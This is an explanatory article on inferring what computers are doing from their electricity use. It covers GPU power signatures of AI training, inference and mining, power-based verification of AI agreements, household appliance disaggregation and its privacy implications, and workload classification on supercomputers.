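# Inferring what computers are doing from their power use

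## How computing shows up in electricity use

A computer draws more electricity when it works harder, and different kinds of work load it in different patterns. Some jobs run at full load for hours, some pause every second or so while the processors exchange results, and others wait for users to type something. Someone with a record of a computer's power use over time, called a power trace, can therefore learn something about the job without seeing its code or data. How much they can learn depends on the job, the meter and whether anyone has tried to disguise the pattern.

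A trace's workload is the kind of job that produced it. Recent interest centres on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. AI developers use them for training, which changes a model's parameters (the numbers that store what the model has learned), and for inference, which runs the finished model to produce output without changing its parameters. Laboratories also use GPUs to run physical simulations, and cryptocurrency miners have used them too.

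Electricity planners want to tell these workloads apart because the power used for training can change by a very large amount in a fraction of a second. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues estimate in *EasyRider* (2026) that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while the chips compute and 7 MW while they communicate, a change too fast for any generator to follow. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) is about finding such loads in the readings utilities collect from their own networks.

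Computer owners worry about theft of computing power. *SoK* (2021), a survey of malware that mines cryptocurrency on other people's machines, explains that attackers want more computing power without paying for the extra electricity.

The newest reason to infer computing from power use comes from proposed agreements on AI, some of which would let a data centre serve existing models but limit the training of new ones. The operator runs the computers, the verifier is an outside party that checks them, and the declared work is the set of jobs the operator has reported. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask whether a verifier who does not trust the operator can tell from power use alone that a site supposedly serving models is training one.

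### From the transistor to the grid connection

A digital chip contains billions of transistors, tiny switches that pass voltages to one another along wires. Every wire and every transistor input stores a little charge, as a capacitor does. To turn a 0 into a 1 the chip fills that capacitance from the power supply, and to turn the 1 back into a 0 it drains the charge away. The energy ends up as heat. One round trip costs C × V², where C is the capacitance and V the supply voltage, so the switching power of a whole chip is roughly

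P = A × C × V² × f

where f is the clock frequency and A is the share of the capacitance that switches in an average tick of the clock. The program acts mainly through A. Matrix multiplication keeps the arithmetic units busy and pushes A up, while a program that waits for data from memory lets it fall. Chips also change f and V as they run, to save energy or to avoid overheating, and they can cut the clock signal to blocks that have nothing to do. Some current leaks through the transistors even when nothing switches, which is one reason an idle chip still draws power.

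In *LLM-PowerTrace*, an open collection of GPU recordings, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of clock speed by running the same inference jobs at a series of fixed speeds. They used an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU with a rated maximum of 700 W. Mean power rose from 184 W at 345 MHz to 535 W at the top setting, while the time per request fell from 14.4 to 5.7 seconds. The same job can therefore produce quite different power traces. The energy used per calculation also changes with clock speed, which makes it harder to count calculations from a meter.

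Jensen and colleagues trace electricity from a 13.8-kilovolt utility connection to the processor, which runs at 0.8 to 1.2 volts. On the way, it passes through an on-site substation, uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs, which carry the load through a short outage), and the distribution units and cables that feed each rack. A verifier could in principle put a sensor at any of these points. Near the chip, regulating circuits smooth out events shorter than about a millisecond, so the phases of a program can be distinguished but single operations cannot.

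*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026), from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a US government laboratory in Colorado, describes power use at the levels above the chip. A node, or server, draws power for its GPUs, ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and fans. NLR's nodes have four H100 GPUs and two CPUs. A standard rack holds about 8 to 12 such servers, and a hall holds many racks. The facility adds cooling and other equipment, although computing can make up as much as 90% of a site's demand. Uninterruptible power supplies blur this total less than one might expect, because they are designed for grid faults rather than swings that last for seconds. Some operators now add equipment to smooth those swings, which changes what a meter upstream can detect.

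Much of the averaging comes from adding together the power use of many chips. The combined fluctuation grows in proportion to the number of chips if they fluctuate in lockstep, but only with the square root of that number if they fluctuate independently, because their ups and downs then partly cancel. For example, 10,000 GPUs that each vary by 100 W around a mean of 500 W draw 5 MW on average. That total varies by about 10 kW (0.2%) if the GPUs vary independently and by 1 MW (20%) if they vary in lockstep. A large training run, whose GPUs work in lockstep, can therefore stand out at the grid connection, while thousands of small unrelated jobs add up to a nearly steady load.

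The limited measurements available are consistent with chips changing their power draw together during training. Vercellino and colleagues ran a training job on 2, 4, 8 and 16 nodes and found that the standard deviation of its power grew in proportion to the number of nodes, as expected if the nodes work in lockstep. That standard deviation covers the whole session, so it also reflects slower changes such as loading and evaluation. Inference can synchronise chips too. Wang and colleagues found that when several GPUs shared one model, the steepest one-second changes in the whole node's power were, at the median, 93% of the sum of the single-chip changes.

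### What each kind of work looks like

Large operators rarely disclose how their facilities draw power, so most public evidence comes from laboratories. The NLR team recorded the power use of AI jobs every 0.1 seconds on the laboratory's supercomputer, Kestrel, and released the recordings as *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), with notes on each job's model, type and number of nodes. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues measured a larger server at Brookhaven National Laboratory, but only once a minute, in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024).

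| Machine | Work | Power |
|---|---|---|
| NLR node, four H100s (rated maximum 3.52 kW) | Idle | 0.42 kW |
| | Inference with Llama-3 70B, many requests | 2.8–2.9 kW |
| | Training Stable Diffusion on 16 nodes, per node | 0.75–3.0 kW |
| Brookhaven node, eight H100s (rated maximum 10.2 kW) | Idle | 1.86 kW |
| | Training an image classifier, small batches | 4.68 kW |
| | Training the same classifier, large batches | 6.26 kW |
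| | Training Llama2-13b | 7.92 kW |
| | GPU stress test | 7.97 kW |

A machine's power level mostly reflects how hard it is working. At NLR, a node running inference drew nearly as much power as a node at the peak of training. At Brookhaven, language-model training came within about 50 W of a stress test that computes nothing useful, while changing the batch size (the number of examples processed at once) changed the power draw of a single training task by more than 1.5 kW. Only idle machines are easy to identify by power level. Idle H100s at NLR averaged 72.5 W, and the average varied little between chips. To distinguish other workloads, an observer needs to see how power draw changes over time.

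**Training** proceeds in repeated steps, or iterations. In each step, the chips run a batch of examples forward through the model, work backward to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and update the parameters. When many GPUs share the job, they must pool their results before the next step can begin, and power drops while they do. The iteration cadence, or the rate at which steps repeat, is about once a second in large synchronous runs, though *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured power swings with periods from one second to tens of seconds.

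Sources do not fully agree on whether power rises or falls during the exchange of results. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* describes a brief spike, while Jensen and colleagues report a fall of 80% on an H100. Most other accounts also describe a fall. The swings would have the same rhythm in either case.

Wang and colleagues recorded finer structure in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data. The forward pass draws high power for a short time. The backward pass draws it for longer and less evenly, since a typical layer needs two matrix multiplications in the backward pass and only one in the forward pass. When the job saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, power drops almost to the level of an idle GPU. These drops appear often in their traces because they saved every four steps by default, much more often than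 a production run would.

When NLR fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, power use fluctuated rapidly after about three minutes of loading, and the dips grew more pronounced as the team added nodes. Power varied most with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, where the total for 16 nodes moved between about 12 and 48 kW. The largest swings came while the job was generating images to test the model. This step is inference, so a single training run can show more than one power pattern. Nodes running the same job can also dip at different times. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows individual dips during heavy computing on eight nodes training a Llama model, probably because some processors were waiting for values from others.

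**Inference** in a language model has two phases. In prefill, the GPU reads the whole prompt in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. In decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and spends much of its time fetching data from memory. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) puts prefill at 80 to 90% of a GPU's rated power and decode at 40 to 60%. *AIMeter* (2025) reports that peak power differed by nearly 90 W between the two phases for a small Llama model, in a test with a 15-second pause between them. Real servers have no such pause and mix new prompts with half-finished answers in the same batch. In Wilkins and colleagues' recordings, power follows the number of requests in progress.

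The power trace depends on how users send requests as well as on the software. Wang and colleagues replayed two stretches of real request traffic to the same model on the same two H200 GPUs. Under steady traffic, both GPUs stayed near their power limit except for a few short dips. Under bursty traffic, their combined power jumped between about 280 W and 1.1 kW.

Inference can also draw power in a regular cycle. In other tests, the same team kept exactly 32 requests in progress, all with answers of equal length, so whole batches finished and restarted together and the power pattern repeated every few seconds. Public traffic is rarely that uniform, but a company processing a long queue of similar documents might come close.

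**Mining** should produce a flat power trace. A mining program tries one number after another in the same formula until it finds a winning result. It needs little data and no coordination between chips, so nothing in the work itself makes the power rise or fall. *Ethereum Emissions* (2021) reports a median of 109 W per card from the years when people mined the currency Ethereum on GPUs, and estimates about 746 W at the wall for a rig of six. These typical wattages do not show how steady the draw was.

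**Scientific codes** have no common power pattern. Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations, held NLR's H100s at about 696 W each, and two solutions in a row appeared as two plateaus. An observer who looked only at flatness could mistake this for mining. A simulation that advances in time steps and exchanges data between nodes after each one could produce its own repeating pattern, which might be mistaken for training.

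### What a meter keeps and what it loses

A meter's sampling rate is the number of readings it takes per second, in hertz (Hz), and its averaging window is the length of time each reading covers. A power spectrum sorts the variation in a trace by how often it repeats, so a regular cycle appears as a narrow peak even when noise makes it hard to see in the trace itself. Jensen and colleagues show a trace whose deepest dips are about 22 seconds apart and whose spectrum has a prominent peak near 1/22 Hz.

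A training run might complete 0.9 steps a second, the rate Kimpson and colleagues use to illustrate their simulated data centre. They sample the data centre's power use at 20 Hz, which gives about 22 readings per step, enough to show when power is high and low within each step. Five minutes of data cover 270 steps, and the spectrum has a peak at 0.9 Hz that an analyst could distinguish from another rhythm only about 0.003 Hz away.

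At 1 Hz the meter takes barely one reading per cycle, and a rhythm needs more than two to be identifiable. Each reading lands a tenth of a cycle earlier in the pattern than the one before, so the readings trace out a slow wave that takes ten seconds to repeat, and the spectrum has its peak at 0.1 Hz. Engineers call this false rhythm an alias. Averaging weakens it as well. A window of τ seconds multiplies the height of a smooth wave of frequency f by

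|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

which for 0.9 Hz and a one-second window comes to 0.11. A 100 W swing shrinks to 11 W and turns up at the wrong frequency. An analyst might still notice it, but would have trouble saying what it was.

A household meter that stores one figure every 15 minutes averages across 810 full cycles. The highs and lows cancel, and more data can't recover the rhythm. The average level and its changes over the day remain visible, but a daily pattern may not distinguish inference from training. In an NLR simulation of a 1 MW inference centre, load rose after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m. as users came and went. A simulated 10 MW centre running training jobs also had a daily pattern at moderate use, because people submit jobs during the day.

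The position of the sensor matters as much as its speed. The easiest readings to get are GPU counters, the values for power, temperature and activity that the chip reports through the maker's software. NVIDIA chips refresh the power value only about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025). *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) tested 70 GPUs and found errors of up to about 5% either way. It also found that the ordinary reading on an H100 is an average over a full second, while the newer "instant" reading covers 25 milliseconds. A file with ten lines per second may therefore contain much less detail than it seems to, and Wang and colleagues warn that the reading they logged for most inference runs makes peaks shorter than a second look smaller.

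A verifier would also have to trust the operator's software to report the counter readings accurately. A current probe, a sensor clamped around a supply cable, bypasses that software. A facility meter on the supply of a rack, a hall or a whole data centre does too, but it measures many machines together.

### Two ways of being wrong

Whatever sensor records a trace, the program that interprets it is often a classifier, which learns from labelled examples to assign traces to workload types. Two rates describe how well any such detector works. The detection rate is the share of forbidden work that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of permitted work that it flags by mistake. Neither means much alone, since a detector that flags everything catches every violation. Most detectors compute a score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates.

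Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when tests are frequent. A verifier who tests every five-minute stretch at one site runs 288 tests a day, so at a 1% rate an honest operator would face about three false alarms daily. False alarms also make up a larger share of all alarms when forbidden training is rare. If one stretch in a thousand contains forbidden training and the detector catches 95% of those, it would flag 95 stretches correctly and 999 wrongly out of 100,000, so more than nine alarms in ten would be false. The permitted work used in a test also affects how accurate a detector appears, because training is far easier to tell from an idle machine than from busy inference.

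### Power sensors among six layers of verification

Proposals to use power measurements to verify AI agreements combine them with other methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. The first uses security features inside AI chips to log what the chips do. The second and third use devices outside the chips. Network taps intercept the data passing between chips, and analog sensors record physical quantities such as power. The other three layers rely on whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

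In the third layer, the operator declares its jobs, and the verifier re-runs samples of them on trusted chips to check that the declarations are accurate. The meter is mainly used to estimate how much computing the site did in total. If the declared jobs fall short of that total, something else was running. Baker also co-wrote the paper with Kimpson that tries to recognise the kind of work from the same power readings.

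A verifier could add such sensors to existing data centres, whereas the first layer might require operators to replace insecure chips. But someone has to build and install the sensors, and probably run a separate trusted cluster for the analysis. Meters at known sites also give no information about data centres that the verifier has never found. Baker and colleagues list the basic step of predicting how much power a given job should draw on a given cluster as an open problem. They expect that operators could get around both the on-chip and off-chip layers until research on such problems is much further along.

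## Recognising household appliances from one meter

In the early 1980s, a utility that wanted to know how much electricity refrigerators or water heaters used in real homes had to enter each house and wire a sensor to each appliance. George Hart, Ed Kern and Fred Schweppe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) looked for a way to get the same figures from outside, using only the voltage and current where the supply enters the building. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for US utilities, paid for the work. Engineers call this technique nonintrusive load monitoring. They also call it energy disaggregation, because it splits a building's total electricity use into the amounts used by individual appliances.

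The approach depends on what Hart (1984), in *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Data Acquisition Method*, called signatures, which are characteristics of an appliance that an observer can pick out of the combined load. A verifier looking for AI training in a data centre's power trace has much the same problem, and engineers have been testing solutions to the household version for four decades.

### Hart's method

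Hart's monitor measures two kinds of power. Real power, in watts, is the rate at which an appliance uses energy. Reactive power, in volt-amperes reactive (VAR), describes energy that flows into a motor's magnetic field and back out during each cycle of the mains. A heater has almost no reactive power, so a heater and a motor of equal wattage have different signatures.

*Non-intrusive appliance monitor apparatus*, a patent by Hart, Kern and Schweppe (1989), describes the procedure. The monitor takes a reading about once a second and corrects it for changes in the supply voltage. Without that correction, a rise from 110 to 120 volts would increase a heater's draw from 840 W to 1,000 W, which would look like another appliance switching on.

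Next, the monitor looks for steps in power. It waits until the readings have stayed within about 35 W and 35 VAR for two seconds, then subtracts the previous steady level from the new one. The wait lets it ignore the surge of current when a motor starts. Over days or weeks, the program groups steps of similar size into clusters. A cluster of increases and a cluster of equally large decreases probably belong to the same appliance. The program pairs each switch-on with a later switch-off and multiplies the appliance's power by the time between them to get the energy used.

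The program identifies the appliance by consulting a table. In the patent's example, a refrigerator adds 100 to 500 W on one of the two lines that supply an American house, while an electric water heater adds about 4,000 W spread across both. Timing also helps, because a stove burner switches itself on and off within seconds, while an oven does so over minutes.

Suppose a house has four appliances and nothing else is running:

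| Time | Change in real power | Change in reactive power | New total | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | +150 W | +100 VAR | 150 W | Refrigerator on |
| 7:05 | +2,000 W | 0 | 2,150 W | Kettle on |
| 7:08 | −2,000 W | 0 | 150 W | Kettle off |
| 7:15 | −150 W | −100 VAR | 0 | Refrigerator off |
| 7:30 | +1,500 W | 0 | 1,500 W | Heater on |
| 7:40 | +640 W | +120 VAR | 2,140 W | Vacuum cleaner on |
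| 7:50 | −640 W | −120 VAR | 1,500 W | Vacuum cleaner off |
| 8:00 | −1,500 W | 0 | 0 | Heater off |

The kettle ran for three minutes and used 0.1 kilowatt-hours (kWh). The heater ran for half an hour and used 0.75 kWh.

### Why the total is not enough

In this example, the refrigerator and kettle together draw 2,150 W and 100 VAR, while the heater and vacuum cleaner draw 2,140 W and 120 VAR. Both differences are smaller than the monitor's tolerance, so someone who saw a single reading of 2,146 W could not tell which pair was running. The steps in power identify the pair, because only the kettle produces a jump of 2,000 W.

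Hart also described a method that works from totals alone. *Multi Label Restricted Boltzmann Machine for Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring* (2019) gives the usual formula. Let P be the measured total and Pᵢ the power of appliance i, and let sᵢ be 1 if that appliance is on and 0 if it is off. The program looks for the values of s that minimise

|P − (s₁P₁ + s₂P₂ + … + sₙPₙ)|

Four appliances have 16 combinations of on and off, 20 have about a million and 30 have about a billion, so the time needed to check them all grows exponentially with the number of appliances. *NILMTK* (2014), which introduced an open-source toolkit for comparing these methods, likens the task to subset sum, a hard problem in computer science that involves finding which numbers in a list add up to a target.

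Computing time is probably the lesser difficulty in a single home, since rounding every appliance to the nearest watt allows much faster methods. The greater difficulty is ambiguity, which a faster computer can't remove. If 20 appliances draw up to 20,000 W in total, their million on-off combinations share about 20,000 distinguishable totals, so each total matches roughly 50 combinations on average. The method also has to assign all the measured power to appliances on its list. *Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programming for State-based Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring* (2021) points out that it therefore goes wrong when the house contains an unlisted appliance.

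Matching totals also treats each instant separately, which the review *Towards trustworthy Energy Disaggregation* (2022) calls the method's major shortcoming. As a result, the method could report that the heater and vacuum cleaner had replaced the kettle and refrigerator for just one second.

### How well it works in real homes

A prototype of Hart's monitor detected 75 to 90% of the on and off events of the appliances it tracked in three homes. A larger field test in 1987 and 1988 used four houses in the north-eastern United States, where the researchers also metered individual appliances. *Non-Intrusive Electrical Load Monitoring, a Technique for Reduced Cost Load Research* (Norford et al., 1992) reports that the monitor found all 25 metered appliances, though it tracked some much better than others. One water heater produced only 2 anomalies in 117 events. Stove burners switched too quickly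 for the monitor, which needed three steady one-second readings, and at two houses the team had to adjust the clustering before the monitor detected the refrigerator. The monitor also missed a clothes dryer switching off, so it recorded the dryer as running from late one evening until the middle of the next day.

Later researchers tried to use the whole history of the trace. A hidden Markov model treats an appliance as moving between states, such as off, cooling and defrosting, each with its own typical power and its own probabilities of changing to the others. A factorial version combines one such model per appliance and searches for the set of histories that best explains the total. This makes it less likely to infer improbable second-by-second swaps, but the search is large because ten appliances with three states each have 59,049 joint states.

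To compare methods, researchers use public recordings of homes in which some appliances also had their own meters, and usually report an F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "on" reports that are right) and recall (the share of actual "on" times that are detected), and a perfect detector scores 1. Accuracy would be misleading for appliances that are rarely on. In REFIT, a set of recordings from 20 British homes, the typical microwave is on 0.27% of the time, so a program that always reports "off" is right 99.7% of the time.

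*Event-driven Two-stage Solution to Non-intrusive Load Monitoring* (2021) found that, on one dataset sampled at 50 Hz, a factorial hidden Markov model had a higher F1 score than both Hart's step detector and total matching for eight of ten appliances. All three had low precision. The paper's own method, which combines step detection with a hidden Markov model, reached 0.98.

Programs seldom score that high on houses they weren't trained on. In *Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning*, Ombiro (2026) trained 270 combinations of model, input features and training method to detect five appliances in REFIT, a dataset with a reading about every eight seconds. The average F1 was 0.548 when the training and test data came from the same houses, and 0.447 when the test houses were new. Houses differ in their appliances, background load and occupants'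 routines, and a program can learn these quirks instead of a dishwasher's typical power pattern. The appliance being detected explained 38% of the variation in scores, and the choice of model only 8%.

Neural networks, which learn patterns directly from long stretches of a trace, have the best published scores on REFIT, from 0.63 to 0.91, but those scores come from different tests. The 0.63 came from three houses that the developers had kept out of training. Another team re-ran the same design on a blend of data and got 0.83, but didn't state whether any houses appeared in both the training and test portions. In new houses under Ombiro's own protocol, a neural network scored 0.450, or 0.496 after calibration, little better than the simpler methods.

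Results were also mixed in *Ask for Any Appliance* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, September 2026), which trained a single small model on seven public datasets with readings between 1 and 60 seconds apart. The user describes an appliance in words and the model estimates its consumption, whereas earlier systems usually needed a separate network for each appliance. On homes and periods kept out of training, the model detected events with an F1 of 0.556. It did poorly on kinds of appliance it had not been trained on. Ten example recordings helped it find microwaves but not dishwashers, whose cycles last about an hour, too long to fit in a short example.

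The same model's estimates were off by an average of 252 W while an appliance was running. *Multi-Appliance Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring via Label-Preserving Aggregate Recomposition and Prediction Consistency* (2026) reports errors of 8.5 to 14.6 W in unseen households, but such averages normally include the hours when appliances are off. REFIT's typical kettle draws about 2.7 kW and is on 0.7% of the time, so a program that never detected it would have an average error of just 19 W.

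Slower meters make appliances harder to recognise. Hart and colleagues recommended about one reading a second, warned of more errors below that rate, and saw no apparent advantage in going above ten. With 15-minute averages, a 2,000 W kettle that boils for three minutes adds 400 W to one reading, the same as a 400 W appliance that runs for the full 15 minutes. Averaging removes the steps in power that Hart's method relies on. It least obscures large loads that run for hours, such as electric heating.

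### From appliances to television programmes

Hart worried early on about what else his monitor could reveal. *Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows* (Hart, 1989) describes one test home where the trace suggested that somebody showered at noon each day, which the residents confirmed. In another home, Hart could tell when the bed was made, because it was a water bed and its heater ran for shorter periods under the blankets. He imagined police using the monitor to detect a dissident's printing press and burglars using it to time a break-in. The device could sit on a utility pole, so residents might never know about it.

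Most of the scientists and engineers Hart consulted saw no danger. He disagreed, and wanted electricity use to be as private in law as a telephone call. He also noted that a household could mask its activity by charging and discharging a storage device, though the masking would itself be noticeable.

By 2011 some German homes had meters that took a reading every two seconds and sent it over the internet. In *Multimedia Content Identification Through Smart Meter Power Usage Profiles*, Greveler, Glösekötter and colleagues (2012) used one of these meters to work out which film a television was showing. Their main test television was a liquid-crystal display that dimmed its backlight in dark scenes and drew about 70 W more for a white picture than for a black one.

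The team predicted a film's power trace from its frames, so they never had to record the trace in advance. They calculated the average brightness of each frame and converted it to a predicted power, which rises with brightness up to a fairly dark grey and then levels off. They averaged the prediction over two-second periods so they could compare it directly with the meter readings. For the opening five minutes of two films and a television episode, the correlation between predicted and measured power was between 0.93 and 0.98. Apart from the television, only lights and devices on standby were running.

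To search for a film, they split it into five-minute chunks and looked for correlations above 0.85. A long dark scene followed by a long bright one resembles a lamp switching on, so they discarded chunks with such simple shapes. They then tested 12 chunks against a library of 653 films and programmes. For the chosen settings, the paper's text reports 11 correct identifications and one false match, but its results table lists 8 correct identifications and no false matches.

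The search also produced an average of 35.5 false matches a day from the other appliances in a home of four people. Many were easy to dismiss because the change in power was too large for a television, such as a jump of 4,000 W. Requiring two matching chunks from the same film removed the rest in these tests, although a library of every film ever made would presumably produce more chance matches. Results also varied among the six televisions tested. One Sony gave no usable match, and another, whose backlight power changed little, matched only one of the four items tested. Cinema films were nearly always identifiable, but news and talk shows were often impossible to identify because their lighting is even.

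Live television is an easier target because an observer needs to compare only a few dozen channels and knows what each is showing. *Identification of TV Channel Watching from Smart Meter Data Using Energy Disaggregation* (2020) reports 93.6% accuracy in choosing among 20 channels. The conditions were favourable, with one television in the house and no time lag between its signal and the reference recordings. The researchers added the power use of other appliances from a public dataset.

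### Web pages from a wall socket

A television's power trace is much the same each time it plays the same film. A computer's is less predictable, because other programs run in the background and a web page may download at a different speed on each visit. In *Current Events*, Clark, Mustafa and colleagues (2013) tested whether an observer could still identify the page a computer was loading from its power trace.

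Researchers put a small resistor inside a wall outlet and recorded the current 250,000 times a second, half a million times as often as the German meter. A script loaded the front pages of 51 websites at least 90 times each. The team converted each recording into a spectrum, divided it into 500 frequency bands and trained a separate classifier to recognise each page. They used half of the 9,240 recordings, all made on two MacBooks, for training and the other half for testing. Average precision and recall were both 99%.

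Encrypting the connection made little difference, because most of the signal comes from the processors as they work on the page. Background music and a word processor did not affect recognition of the one page tested with them. When traffic went through Tor, an anonymity network that slows and reroutes connections, the classifier recognised only 2 of 91 visits to Google's front page.

Performance fell similarly when the computer changed. A classifier trained on a MacBook and tested on a Lenovo laptop running Windows never exceeded 10% in precision or recall. Training it on examples from both machines raised both figures to about 98% for the same five pages. Like Ombiro's programs in unfamiliar homes, the classifier had learned details of the machine along with the activity. The test did not show whether a classifier trained on many machines would work on a new one.

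Clark and colleagues also tested 441 pages that were absent from training and found a false-alarm rate of 1.6% across all 51 classifiers. If that rate counts each classifier's decision separately, an unfamiliar page would set off 0.8 false alarms on average. That would be a serious problem for an observer following ordinary browsing, because most of it involves pages outside any list of 51.

The high sampling rate was partly unnecessary, since precision and recall stayed above 90% until the simulated rate fell below 4 kHz. That is still thousands of times faster than a household meter, so the result is little evidence of what someone could learn about browsing from an electricity bill or even a two-second trace.

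### From kettles to servers

Some of this applies directly to data centres. The power draws of servers on one supply add up like those of appliances, and a verifier can record known jobs in advance and look for their signatures in the total. A job that starts or stops on many machines at once produces a step change in total power that Hart's monitor would detect.

Reactive power is less useful because many computer power supplies contain circuits that correct it. Norford and colleagues warned that after such correction, a bank of fluorescent lamps might look no different from a computer or a space heater once running steadily. They turned instead to the brief power patterns at switch-on, but these help little with servers that stay on for months while their jobs change.

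In his overview *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring*, Hart sorts appliances into those that are on or off, those with several fixed states, and those whose power varies continuously, like a light dimmer. He considered the last kind difficult because it produces no clear steps in power use. The power use of a GPU answering users' requests often varies continuously too.

A kettle's signature also comes from how it is built. It only boils water and draws nearly the same power every time, but a server can run any program, including ones nobody had written when the verifier made the reference recordings. The server's operator can also change a job's signature, for instance by lowering the clock speed.

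## Recognising programs on supercomputers and spotting cryptocurrency mines

Supercomputer operators often don't know exactly what their users are running. The scheduling software logs a name for each program, but the name may be as uninformative as "a.out", and closer monitoring can slow the machine down. In a case that came to light in 2014, researchers mined cryptocurrency on a supercomputer belonging to the US National Science Foundation. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) cites this case and tests whether an operator could instead identify programs from their power use.

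### Benchmarks on one rack and one server

Copos and Peisert put a single sensor on the power supply to a rack of 36 servers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California and recorded the current 120 times a second. They ran each of 12 benchmark programs, which imitate common scientific calculations, 50 times. They cut the recordings into two-second windows and described each window by figures such as its peak, spread and strength of fluctuations. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, learned to match those figures to programs.

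Two programs finished too quickly to test. Of the other ten, six had an F1 score above 0.85, and the classifier made no mistakes on three that drew a lot of current. It did worst on programs whose current showed little pattern. One of these, EP, drew almost constant current, and the classifier was right only about half the times it reported EP. It often confused EP with CG, another program with nearly constant current, and recognised CG only 3% of the time. It also mislabelled parts of most other programs as a sorting program, so it was right only 17% of the times it reported that program.

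Real racks usually run several jobs at once. Adding recordings together to simulate this lowered accuracy for every program, mainly through false positives. One heavy program was still recognised with about 93% precision and recall with ten others in the background.

Despite the 2014 case, the tests included no mining. Copos and Peisert hoped that illicit jobs would stand out from the familiar ones, but their classifier could only label a job as one of the programs it had been trained on. They also did not study deliberate disguise.

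In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures* (2021), Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues adapted the method. They wanted a scheduler that could fit jobs to a varying supply of renewable electricity. Their IBM server's built-in power readings were too coarse, so they put meters between the wall socket and the server's power supplies and took 200 readings a second. Their classifier used the nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar stretch in a library of labelled recordings and copies its label.

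The average F1 was 0.98 on six of the same benchmarks, even though they included EP, CG and the sorting program. The conditions were easy, because each program always ran with the same input and number of threads, and the test used only two runs of each. In a second experiment, the team used versions of the programs that split the work among separate processes, and varied the number of processes. F1 fell to 0.85, with EP and the sorting program again among the worst. Accuracy improved when the team gave each process count its own label, so the traces evidently reflected how a program ran as well as what it calculated.

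### Recognising neural networks at MIT

Both of those experiments used ordinary processors. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a public contest with recordings of 3,430 AI training jobs run on GPUs. The task is to identify which of 26 neural-network designs each job was training. The data come from GPU counters, with no external meter. Each recording lasts a minute and has about nine readings a second of seven quantities: power, two temperatures, two measures of activity, and the amounts of memory used and free.

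The best classifier was right 93% of the time on recordings from the middle of a job. It reduced the 3,780 numbers in each recording to 28, which described how much each quantity varied and which quantities rose and fell together. On the first minute of a job, no method was right more than about 83% of the time, possibly because many jobs start by loading and preparing data similarly.

These scores may be too high. A job that used several GPUs produced several recordings, which were probably similar, and the paper doesn't report whether the team kept each job's recordings together when dividing the data into training and test sets. No test used power alone, so it is unclear how much the power readings contributed, though variation in power was among the three most useful features in one model. Every job was a training job, so the contest provides no evidence about whether training can be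 distinguished from inference.

### A year of jobs at Oak Ridge

For *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads* (2024), Karimi, Sattar and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee used unlabelled power readings from every node of the supercomputer Summit throughout 2021. The nodes reported once a second, but the team averaged the readings over ten seconds and across all the nodes in a job. Ten-second averages are far too coarse to show the one-second cadence of a large AI training run.

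The team described each job by 186 figures, mostly counts of rises and falls of various sizes in each quarter of the run. A clustering program then grouped jobs with similar figures. The team kept 119 groups, which contained about 60,000 of the roughly 200,000 jobs. The rest did not form groups large and uniform enough to use.

A neural network trained to assign jobs to these groups was right for 93% of jobs when choosing among 17 groups and 86% when choosing among all 119. Errors were concentrated in certain groups, which may have resembled others too closely or had too few examples. Each group represents a shape of power use that many programs might share, so these figures don't measure how well the network identifies programs.

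Those tests mixed jobs from the whole year. When the team trained the network on earlier months and tested it on later ones, accuracy was usually lower:

| Training data | Groups known | Accuracy, next week | Next month | Next three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 52 | 76% | 71% | 66% |
| 3 months | 80 | 79% | 81% | 66% |
| 6 months | 96 | 90% | 82% | 64% |
| 9 months | 96 | 87% | 92% | 49% |
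| 11 months | 118 | 76% | 58% | – |

More training data did not prevent the decline. Users probably started running new programs and changed old ones, so a verifier who relied on a library of recordings would have to keep updating it.

Karimi and colleagues also built a classifier that labels a job "unknown" if it lies too far from the centre of every known group. It was right 82 to 91% of the time on later jobs from groups missing from the training data. A verifier would need a similar ability, but the test left out the jobs that had never fitted a clean group, and these were the majority.

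Automatic recognition was not yet routine in 2024. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024), a survey of computing centres, found that staff at many of them still searched job data by hand for faulty or wasteful jobs.

### Grouping programs by their power spikes

A GPU can briefly exceed its rated power, which is a problem for a cluster with a tight power budget. Operators can limit these spikes by capping the chip's clock speed, but the best cap depends on the program, and testing each program at every speed takes a long time. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead runs a new program once at full speed, finds the most similar program that the operator has already tested, and uses that program's results to choose a cap.

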